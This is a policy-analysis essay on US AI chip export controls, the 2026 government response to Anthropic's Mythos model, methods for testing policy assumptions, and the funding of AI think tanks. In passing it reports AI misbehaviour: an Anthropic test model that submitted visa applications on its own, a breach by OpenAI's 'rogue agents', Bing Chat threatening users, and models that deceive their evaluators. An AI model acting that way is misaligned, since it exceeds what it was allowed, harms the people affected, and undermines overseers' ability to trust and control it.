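For years Chinese companies could legally rent AI chips they weren't allowed to buy, using them over the internet while the chips stayed in foreign data centres, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Location verification doesn't prevent this, because the chips stay where they are permitted to be. Khan had listed control of cloud computing as an option in 2021. The House later passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but BIS didn't close the gap until November 2026.

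That delay makes the first four years of controls a poor test of whether limiting chips works, because the limits never covered all the chips Chinese developers used. The new rule, which requires Chinese companies to get a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad, should provide a better test. Existing customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or lose access. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them overseas. If they do, the best Chinese models should start to fall further behind in 2027, and the case for the controls will look considerably weaker if that doesn't happen.

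Some supporters of controls would have kept the rentals. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued at CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. A company can cut off a renter at any time but can't take back a chip it has sold, so renting preserves some of the leverage that Khan wanted.

The financial cost is the main objection on the American right. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave the chip bills out of the defence bill because they would harm the American chip industry. Besides the H20 sales at stake in 2025, customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the November rule, according to SemiAnalysis. Lost sales can also weaken the lead that the controls protect, because Nvidia pays for research out of its revenue and its Chinese competitors gain the customers it loses.

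How much Nvidia loses depends on whether it can sell the same chip to someone else. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to an American or European buyer, and the loss is small. BIS evidently thought supply was tight in January 2026, since it asked exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. If the AI boom ends and chips go unsold, the controls will cost much more, and the pressure to relax them will grow.

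### What the lead is for

The claim that a larger American lead is good has been tested least, and the strategic visions disagree about it. The controls don't require companies to use their lead for safety tests, and American developers have so far competed with each other as well as with China. A government that wanted to use the lead for safety would need a second policy to slow its own companies down.

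The controls could also make a race worse by convincing Beijing that Washington intends to hold China down permanently. So far China has reacted mostly as a trading partner would. It has subsidised its own factories, restricted imports of the H20 and, in July 2026, denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These reactions don't show that the controls have made China less careful about AI safety, but they also don't rule out a harsher reaction if one side comes close to superintelligence.

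Events have therefore tested the claims about the industry much better than the claims about strategy. Developers still want as many advanced chips as they can get, and China still can't make enough of them, as CSET expected. The evidence so far counts against the belief that governments could decide who gets the chips, since smuggling may have supplied a third of China's computing power and renting chips was legal until a few weeks ago. It is still unclear whether having fewer chips puts Chinese developers further behind, though the rental rule may provide the first good evidence. The claims that the United States would use a longer lead well and that China would tolerate it are still assumptions.

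## Worked example: the response to Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. Policy institutes therefore had eight weeks to influence the first American response to Mythos, compared with the roughly three years they spent studying chip export controls before Washington imposed them.

### Policy windows

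A *policy window* is a short period in which decision makers are ready to act on a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that three processes run largely independently: officials notice problems, often because of a crisis; specialists work out proposals and criticise each other's; and elections, appointments and public opinion change what politicians want. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes officials willing to act, and they then tend to choose from the proposals that specialists have ready.

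Policy windows soon close. Officials may take some action and feel they have dealt with the matter, or a new crisis may distract them. Some windows open on a schedule, such as the one for the annual defence bill, but Mythos opened one at short notice.

An institute can't research, check and write a good proposal in a few weeks, so it needs to have done most of the work beforehand. Two of the ideas in the memo IAPS wrote after Mythos in 2026 were more than a year old. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted to the White House in March 2025, had already proposed an emergency council of experts called REACT. It had also suggested that the government share secret threat information with AI companies, on the model of an existing intelligence programme.

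The drawback, as Kingdon observed, is that advocates often start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. Officials in a hurry may take the proposal that looks most finished. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on the day Trump signed his order, and Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. She found that it specified the parts that could be done quickly, above all the override of state AI laws, much more fully than the tests and auditors meant to replace those laws. If Congress enacted the quick parts first, California's law could disappear years before the federal system worked.

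### Eight weeks to an executive order

Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, but didn't release it to the public. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, Mythos later reportedly proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. The administration, which had spent its first year removing AI rules, began to discuss new ones. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that companies might have to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do.

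In May, IAPS published *After Mythos*, a memo in which Rosen and Covino made ten recommendations to the White House and noted that it was already weighing executive action. On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on a planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21 but called it off a few hours beforehand. Newsday (2026) reported his concern that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, cites press reports that attribute the delay to objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. BGR compared the May draft with the order Trump signed on June 2 and found two notable changes. The draft had let the government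 examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners, while the final order allowed up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the consultations.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software vulnerabilities, check them and distribute patches. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer those models for early government access and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

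### Ten recommendations and one order

The table compares the memo's recommendations with the order. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

| IAPS recommendation | What the order contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect AI models and data centres from theft and sabotage | A statement that theft is a concern, but no task for any agency | Absent |
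| 2. Track rivals' AI and define warning signs | Nothing | Absent |
| 3. Automate cyber defence, starting with pilots on federal networks | More AI-based defensive tools for agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities | Adopted in another form |
| 4. Dedicate computing power to safety and security research | Nothing | Absent |
| 5. Make the intelligence director's office the hub for information on AI risks | A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury | Adopted in another form |
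| 6. Have CAISI test models that companies use internally | Voluntary access, timed to a planned release | Absent |
| 7. Give AI agents in federal networks identifiers | Nothing | Absent |
| 8. Fund research on testing and accredit outside evaluators | A classified government test with no stated role for outsiders | Adopted in another form |
| 9. Create a reserve corps of cleared experts, and REACT | Wider hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Adopted in another form |
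| 10. Put CAISI into law with at least $84 million a year | No mention of CAISI, though officials must consult its parent agency | Absent |

The White House adopted four of the memo's ten recommendations in a different form and left out the other six. The memo also broke the ten down into 23 specific actions for named agencies, and the order includes none of these in the form IAPS proposed.

On the day of the signing, Rosen and O'Brien wrote in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI* that the order "advances several recommendations" from the memo. That is fair if one compares aims. Both documents aim to improve cyber defence, for instance, but IAPS wanted CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to run a joint pilot with the NSA, and the order doesn't provide for one. If an institute describes its recommendations broadly, it will find that governments have followed more of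 them.

The change from an intelligence hub to a Treasury clearinghouse affects what the government can learn. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, while the hub would have combined secret intelligence about attackers with companies' reports on their own models and could also have covered biological threats. The classified test leaves out biological threats too, because it measures only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers wouldn't count as a covered frontier model. Theo Bearman, an IAPS researcher, asked the government to widen the definition for this reason.

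His colleague Joe O'Brien raised the problem of models that companies use only internally. A developer may ask the NSA to assess a model still under development, but the period of government access is counted back from the day the developer plans to share the model. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, that period never begins.

### Export controls where the order had ruled out licences

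The order's section on frontier models states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing them. Lawyers writing for WSGR Data Advisor pointed out that this statement didn't address export controls, and that a model with advanced hacking abilities was a strong candidate for them.

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. The company had just publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5. After identifying vulnerabilities that might let people misuse the models, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, Newsday (2026) reported. It argued that many openly available models had the same vulnerabilities.

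Two weeks later, on June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). It may well have been, though OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight.

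The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had to wait until July 9, after further technical tests. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

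Anthropic therefore accepted under pressure much of what the order had left to its discretion. The administration had declined to create a new power of compulsory control over frontier models, but it already had an older one it could use. Anyone who judged its policy only by the June 2 text would have wrongly concluded that it had rejected compulsory control. Advisers who had checked existing legal authority would have been less surprised. In May the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, had argued against supplying advanced AI to adversaries, but the June directive also shut out users in allied countries.

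### The September accord and the December deadlines

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for early access. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. The secrecy also makes the memo's influence harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether officials used the framework to extend testing to internal models, as IAPS wanted.

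On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord set no dates, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

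A task force called the Super Intelligence Force had to make it more definite. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the defence undersecretary Emil Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

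Under deadlines announced on December 3, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. It must have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

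These commitments now specify who must act and by when, which the September text didn't. They are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. IAPS had asked for a federal system to accredit auditors, which would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient one, and a hiring deadline doesn't help with that.

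Between June and the autumn, the government moved closer to the memo's position. The intelligence director leads the work, companies are to report incidents, and outsiders will have some role in checking them.

### What the institutes believed about rivals

AFPI and CSIS gave different advice in response to the same events, and much of the difference comes from their estimates of how fast others would catch up. Rosen and Covino put China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for AFPI, Mahmood (2026) put the average lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at three months. CSIS reported that, by most assessments, China either already had models with comparable hacking abilities or would have them in slightly less than a year.

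The figures from IAPS and AFPI are hard to reconcile. Hackers in China can download open-weight models, so the AI available to them can't be further behind than the best of those models. Perhaps the two institutes used different tests, or only one of them counted unreleased American models.

If the lag was three months, defenders had from April 7 until early July to fix the flaws a model like Mythos could find, and if it was seven or eight months, they had until November or early December. A 30-day government review before other partners get access uses up a third of the shorter period but only about an eighth of the longer one. Someone who accepts AFPI's figure should want a short review, or want hospitals and software companies to get the model at the same time as the government.

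Mahmood also doubted that defenders could keep up in some fields, because making a deadly virus will probably cost far less than protecting a population from it. So he relied less on patching and called for tighter controls on chips, cloud computing and chipmaking equipment, ways to track and "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects, and plans for AI-enabled cyber and biological crises. He would also require adversaries to prove by technical means that they aren't using AI to threaten American lives.

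Mahmood's premises support the crisis plans better than the attempt to deny adversaries access. He argues that open-weight models catch up in three months, that no government can limit their spread, and that some attacks need little computing power. If he is right, chip controls won't keep those attacks out of a terrorist's reach, though they could still limit how many AI agents a hostile state can run at once.

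CSIS was more hopeful about defence. It argued that AI could find and repair flaws at machine speed if organisations adopted it quickly, ideally within a few months. It therefore recommended a government clearinghouse to set priorities, a new research centre to collect data on breaches, and public money for local utilities, small businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It supported the 30-day review and wanted the review to cover biological weapons, nuclear weapons and models that deceive their evaluators. CSIS acknowledged that the best results for AI-enabled defence still came from pilots and controlled settings, so its central premise has not yet been tested across the country's infrastructure.

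IAPS differed from CSIS mainly in looking further ahead. Rosen and Covino treated Mythos as one sign of a longer trend, with model performance doubling every four months and fully automated AI researchers possible within several years. They therefore wanted CAISI to test internal models and assess the risk of losing control of AI, though neither measure would help with immediate needs such as patching a hospital's computers in June.

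All three institutes wanted the government to have more in-house technical experts and better ways to test models. Officials could have acted on that advice without knowing which estimate of the lag was right.

### Did the memo make a difference?

A recommendation can match a decision because the official read it, because the official and the institute saw the same obvious need, or because the official had already decided and the institute heard about it. The memo's timing doesn't show which of these happened. It carries no exact date, the White House was briefing companies by May 19, and the draft that Politico published on May 22 was nearly identical to the final order, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The memo would have had to influence officials within a few weeks, unless they had seen it before publication.

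The number of matches is weak evidence too. If each of the ten recommendations had a 40 per cent chance of appearing in some form in any order about AI and cybersecurity, we would expect four matches on average even if nobody in the White House had read the memo.

An unusual match would be more informative. Take a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the memo influenced the order. She then learns that the order creates a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. If the chance of that was 60 per cent with the memo's influence and 50 per cent without it, she should raise her estimate only to

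(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23 per cent.

A council named REACT might have had a 30 per cent chance of appearing in the order with the memo's influence and a 1 per cent chance without it, so if the order had created one instead, her estimate should have risen to 88 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the absence of IAPS's most distinctive ideas is stronger evidence than the presence of its common ones.

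Successive drafts are better evidence, because they show what changed and sometimes who asked for it. The main change between May and June was to reduce the government's access from 90 days to 30. If the reports about Sacks are right, one well-connected opponent had more visible effect on the text in two weeks than any institute did, though he changed only the length of access and the date of the signing. The shorter access also went against IAPS's advice, since Bearman thought longer access would allow more rigorous tests. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, still thought Sacks had lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document.

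The choice of the NSA shows how hard it is to assign credit. In its 2025 submission, IAPS recommended that the NSA develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities, which is much closer to the order than anything in the 2026 memo. By 2026 IAPS wanted a larger role for CAISI, and so did OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's blueprint gave civilian scientists the job of evaluating frontier models. But the NSA is the obvious agency for secret work on hacking, so the White House could have taken the idea from IAPS's 2025 submission or from the NSA itself.

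The later reporting system also has a rival explanation. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Officials had just learned of an incident late, so they had reason to want earlier warnings even without a memo.

To measure its influence, an institute could write down, before publishing a report, what it expects the government to do without the report. It could also keep dated records of which officials received a draft and ask them afterwards what they used. Officials have reasons to be polite and institutes want to impress their funders, so a changed sentence in a government draft is better evidence of influence than an official's praise.

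### The AI Action Plan as a second test

The IAPS submission of March 14, 2025, is a cleaner comparison, because its date is certain and it came four months before the White House published its AI Action Plan. The test is still imperfect, because the submission allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so officials could have copied a paragraph without saying so.

IAPS welcomed the plan's call to explore location verification for AI chips, a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and closer monitoring of foreign AI projects. The institute's submission had asked for something similar in each case. The plan did not include REACT, which IAPS proposed again a year later, again without success.

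Location verification is the most likely case of real influence. Onni Aarne, who advised IAPS on computing policy, says that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on the idea in 2024. It is too technical for many officials to have thought of independently. But members of Congress had already put it into the Chip Security Act when the plan appeared, so the White House may have taken it from them. Even then, the idea could have started with IAPS and reached the White House through Congress, and comparing two documents would not reveal most of that route.

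The submission's advice on Nvidia's H20 chip is a warning against judging success too early. IAPS asked for restrictions on the chip only weeks before the administration briefly halted sales, so an observer that spring might have recorded the advice as a success.

The plan's length also made some overlap likely. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it, and a detailed submission on AI security would probably match several of them even if no official had read it. The evidence is consistent with IAPS having helped put location verification on the agenda, but gives little reason to credit the institute with the rest.

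### Threats that need longer preparation

Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could use a private version to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers had a model as capable, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough.

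That is true mainly of companies with strong security teams. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS pointed out that a hospital with a tight budget won't become safer just because it is given a powerful model. Somebody has to adapt the tools to the hospital's systems and install the patches.

Biological threats would still take far longer to prepare for, because people may need a new vaccine rather than a software patch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that AI trained for biological research will also help people design weapons, much as training in software engineering produced hacking abilities. In 2020 the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was extraordinarily fast. If open-weight models match a dangerous new model after three months, a vaccine programme that began on the day of the model's announcement would, at that pace,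 finish eight months too late, even if scientists knew which pathogen to expect. Preparation therefore has to start earlier, with screening orders for genetic material, watching for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. When only the developer can run a model, officials vetting it can take its safeguards into account and have the developer withdraw it if something goes wrong. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say CAISI should now develop tests that assume the safeguards will fail. They fear that without such tests, security agencies will persuade a frightened president that his only choice is a ban.

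Better tests would give officials grounds for allowing harmless models. They would help less with a dangerous model, particularly if a foreign company releases it. An American agency can't stop that release, so the government would depend on whatever defences it had already built.

The paper makes a similar argument about chips. If computing power becomes scarce just as the American military comes to depend on AI, officials won't be able to retrieve the chips they allowed companies to export years earlier.

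They also worry that, after the June restrictions, a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell an administration that took a competitor's products off the market. The planned reporting system could reduce this risk if companies can predict what will happen after they report, which they couldn't in June.

Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have dismissed most such dangers as hypothetical. Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that even Sacks conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were more real, and that opponents of regulation should want narrow, prepared responses because a panicking government will choose broad ones. The events of June support that last point. So far, the federal response to Mythos has addressed biological risks mainly in a section of the science advisers' report. Neither the June order nor the December commitments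 fund screening, surveillance or stockpiles.

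## Checking a recommendation for hidden assumptions and bias

The case for chip controls and the advice that followed Mythos both rested partly on untested claims. An official reading a policy report has to work out what must be true for its recommendation to succeed. She should also ask who paid for the report and which options its authors never considered.

### Taking a proposal apart

CSET published a method for finding assumptions in November 2025. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, begin with four questions about a proposal:

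- **Why govern?** The goal, such as preventing a catastrophe or promoting innovation.
- **What to govern?** The broad area, such as the testing of models or competition between AI companies.
- **Who governs?** The bodies that would act, such as Congress or the developers.
- **How to govern?** The tools they would use, such as enforcing existing laws.

The analyst then checks whether the answers fit together. The goal implies a view about which risks matter and who should be in charge. The analyst compares "who" with "how" to see whether the named bodies exist and can use the tools they are given. The analyst also compares the goal and the area with the tools to see whether the tools would achieve the goal even if used competently. Anything that must be true for the answers to fit together is an assumption of the proposal.

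SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is one of the study's five cases. The bill aimed to reduce the risks of frontier AI while promoting innovation, competition and fair access to the benefits. It addressed "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The first three columns below condense the study's breakdown of the bill. The last column applies the second step and includes some assumptions that the study doesn't list.

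| What to govern | Who governs | How | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building models | Developers | Follow a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down fully | Developers can turn general guidance into practice, and a full shutdown is possible |
| Releasing models | Developers | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk, make harms traceable, report incidents | Tests reveal the risk beforehand, and someone can trace a harm to a model |
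| Compliance | Outside auditors | Check developers and write reports | Enough competent auditors exist, and they get access |
| Which models the law covers | A state agency | Update the definition from 2027 | The state can hire technical experts, and computing power is a fair guide to risk |
| Computing power | Operators of large clusters | Identify customers, assess what they are training, cut them off if necessary | Operators can tell what a customer is doing |
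| Enforcement | The attorney general | Sue developers and protect whistleblowers | The threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do |
| Research | A state agency | Plan a public computing cluster | Wider access helps safety more than it helps misuse |

Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The incident reports and whistleblower protection could still do some good if there were too few auditors, but if computing power were a poor guide to risk, the whole law would apply to the wrong models. For each assumption, an analyst should therefore ask which parts of the proposal would still work if it were false.

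Assumptions can also depend on each other. Of the five proposals, only SB 1047 required a full shutdown, both by the developer and by the company renting out the computing power. But a developer can switch off only the copies it controls, not a stolen one, so the requirement's value depended on how well companies protected their models from theft. Narayanan and colleagues discuss such links in an appendix. They give the example that believing the government *should* oversee frontier AI is of little practical use unless the government has the staff to do it.

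### What the five proposals shared

The other four proposals came from OpenAI, four US senators, a group of 24 scholars, and a coalition of civil society groups that included the AI Now Institute. All were published in 2023 or 2024.

| Assumption | Proposals that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Standards for safety and risk management are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 |
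| Disclosures by companies about AI development are useful | 5 |
| The government has enough technical talent | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and can do the job | 4 |
| Developers can put general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Someone can identify and track risks before they cause harm | 4 |
| Incident reporting is necessary | 3 |
| Protection against theft, watermarks, tracing of harms, or monitoring of computing power works | 2 or 3 each |

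The proposals agreed far more about institutions than about techniques, and they disagreed about who should be in charge. OpenAI's was the only one to give companies the main responsibility for oversight, and it put more of its safeguards at the point of release than during development. Proposals based on the same fear could still lead to different laws. SB 1047 and the scholars' proposal were both motivated by concern about catastrophes, for example, but only the scholars' proposal called for licences.

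CSET advises officials to start with the assumptions that proposals share. If every proposal needs a way to share information, a government can build one before choosing between them. This is sensible, but an assumption isn't more likely to be true because four proposals rely on it. Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that AI auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards, so four of the five proposals may have the same weak point.

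The selection of proposals also affects how much they agree. CSET chose proposals about frontier AI but made an exception for the civil society plan, which focuses on consumer protection, competition and civil rights. That plan was the only one that didn't rely on spotting risks before they cause harm, so without it the proposals would have been unanimous on that point.

The study acknowledges that timing matters but leaves out a fifth question, when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which things should happen. Without it, some assumptions are hard to judge. If a proposal relies on auditors, for example, it may be unclear whether they are assumed to exist today or only by the time the law takes effect. Timing is often the main disagreement in frontier AI policy, so anyone who uses the method should add the question. SB 1047 would have let a state agency start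 updating the definition of a covered model in 2027, which is soon enough if AI improves slowly but late if AI systems are doing most AI research by then.

### How much proof to demand

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law like SB 1047 "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. A month or so later, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers made the argument more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook.

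Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof favours whatever researchers happen to have studied. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published an account of the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew. A shuttle with a 7 per cent chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights more often than not, so nine successes were weak evidence that it was safe.

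They also point out that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They found that five of the Stanford article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI laws might affect. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs and later helped lead the California report on frontier AI. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. Many of the authors listed such positions when they published a longer version of their argument in 2025.

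The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article more sceptically, but they don't refute it. The reply's distinction between two kinds of rules is more useful. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while *process* rules govern how developers go about it, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a national AI safety institute.

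SB 1047 had process rules, which required safety protocols and audits, and a substantive rule, which banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, consists mostly of process rules. The two sides also agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In 2025 Bommasani and many of his co-authors asked governments to make companies disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers from legal action, and plan in advance which evidence should lead to which response.

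Advice based on forecasts can meet a reasonable standard of proof if the standard depends on how much a mistake would cost. To illustrate with invented costs, a ban on release that would certainly prevent a critical harm of $500 million, but would cost $250 million in lost business, is worthwhile only if the harm has at least a 50 per cent chance of happening. A reporting rule that would also certainly prevent the harm, but would cost $5 million, is worthwhile if that chance is at least 1 per cent. A forecast of a new kind of harm is unlikely to support a probability as high as 50 per cent, but it could support one of 1 per cent.

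But reports don't prevent anything by themselves. If there is a one in ten chance that a report leads someone to stop the harm, the required chance rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, which is probably right for one law and a few rich companies, but less clearly so if dozens of states adopt different rules and nobody reads the reports. An adviser who recommends a process rule because of a forecast should say who will read the results and what they could do about them.

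The larger the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to justify the ban. If the harm were $50 billion, a 0.5 per cent chance of it would be enough. People who expect a catastrophe can therefore accept the same rule and still demand very little proof. They need to justify their estimate of the harm's size as well as its probability, and critics who call the probability unknowable need to justify treating it as zero.

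### Who pays for the advice

CSET's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, puts CSET's funding at more than $100 million through 2025 and calls its dependence on a single donor extreme. The same donor was a major supporter of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Dafoe's group began. RAND depends more on federal agencies. According to a history of RAND that Wallsten cites, its strategic research declined because of federal funding and the movement of staff in and out of government.

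Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety work in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation gave $90 million between them, so Coefficient supplied 82 per cent of the four funders' total. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion in 2026 and the other three $700 million, which would reduce Coefficient's share to 59 per cent. The $1 billion looks too high, because Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion to all causes this year and roughly half of that is going to global health charities, so AI safety would have to receive nearly all the rest. If Coefficient gives less than $1 billion, its share will fall below 59 per cent.

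Critics say that such donors steer the debate. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about the harms of AI. A week later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN's supposedly independent AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

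Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, answered the general charge in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stake as the companies. He argued that donors should pay for AI safety work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He said Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents in July, would not exist without such money. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

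Redwood's work is a fair answer to the claim that donors pay only for alarm, since someone had to investigate and no regulator was ready to. But donors can still influence advice by deciding which institutes get the money to exist, without asking any of them to change a sentence. People inside the movement make this criticism too. The essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that Coefficient has enormous power because it is the main or only funder in some fields, and that adding a second funder of the same size would be better than doubling the first. A comment on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread, raised the possibility that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would not fund right-of-centre policy work. The commenter thought donors were entitled to make that choice, but that a donor so important to the field should be open about it. If conservative institutes couldn't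 get this money, agreement among the institutes that do would give an official weaker evidence than it appears to.

The next increase in funding will come partly from AI companies' shares. Smith reports an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that independent scrutiny of AI will depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny, and that the money will shrink just when scrutiny matters most. The first claim is convincing, but the second depends on why share prices fall. If they fall because AI has stopped improving, there is less to scrutinise. If they fall because of competition, companies may cut back on safety tests, and the concern is justified. Donors who spend a tenth of these assets a year would give $37 billion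 at today's estimate, or $18.5 billion if the shares lost half their value. Even the lower figure is far more than the field receives now, although institutes that had expanded in the good years would suffer.

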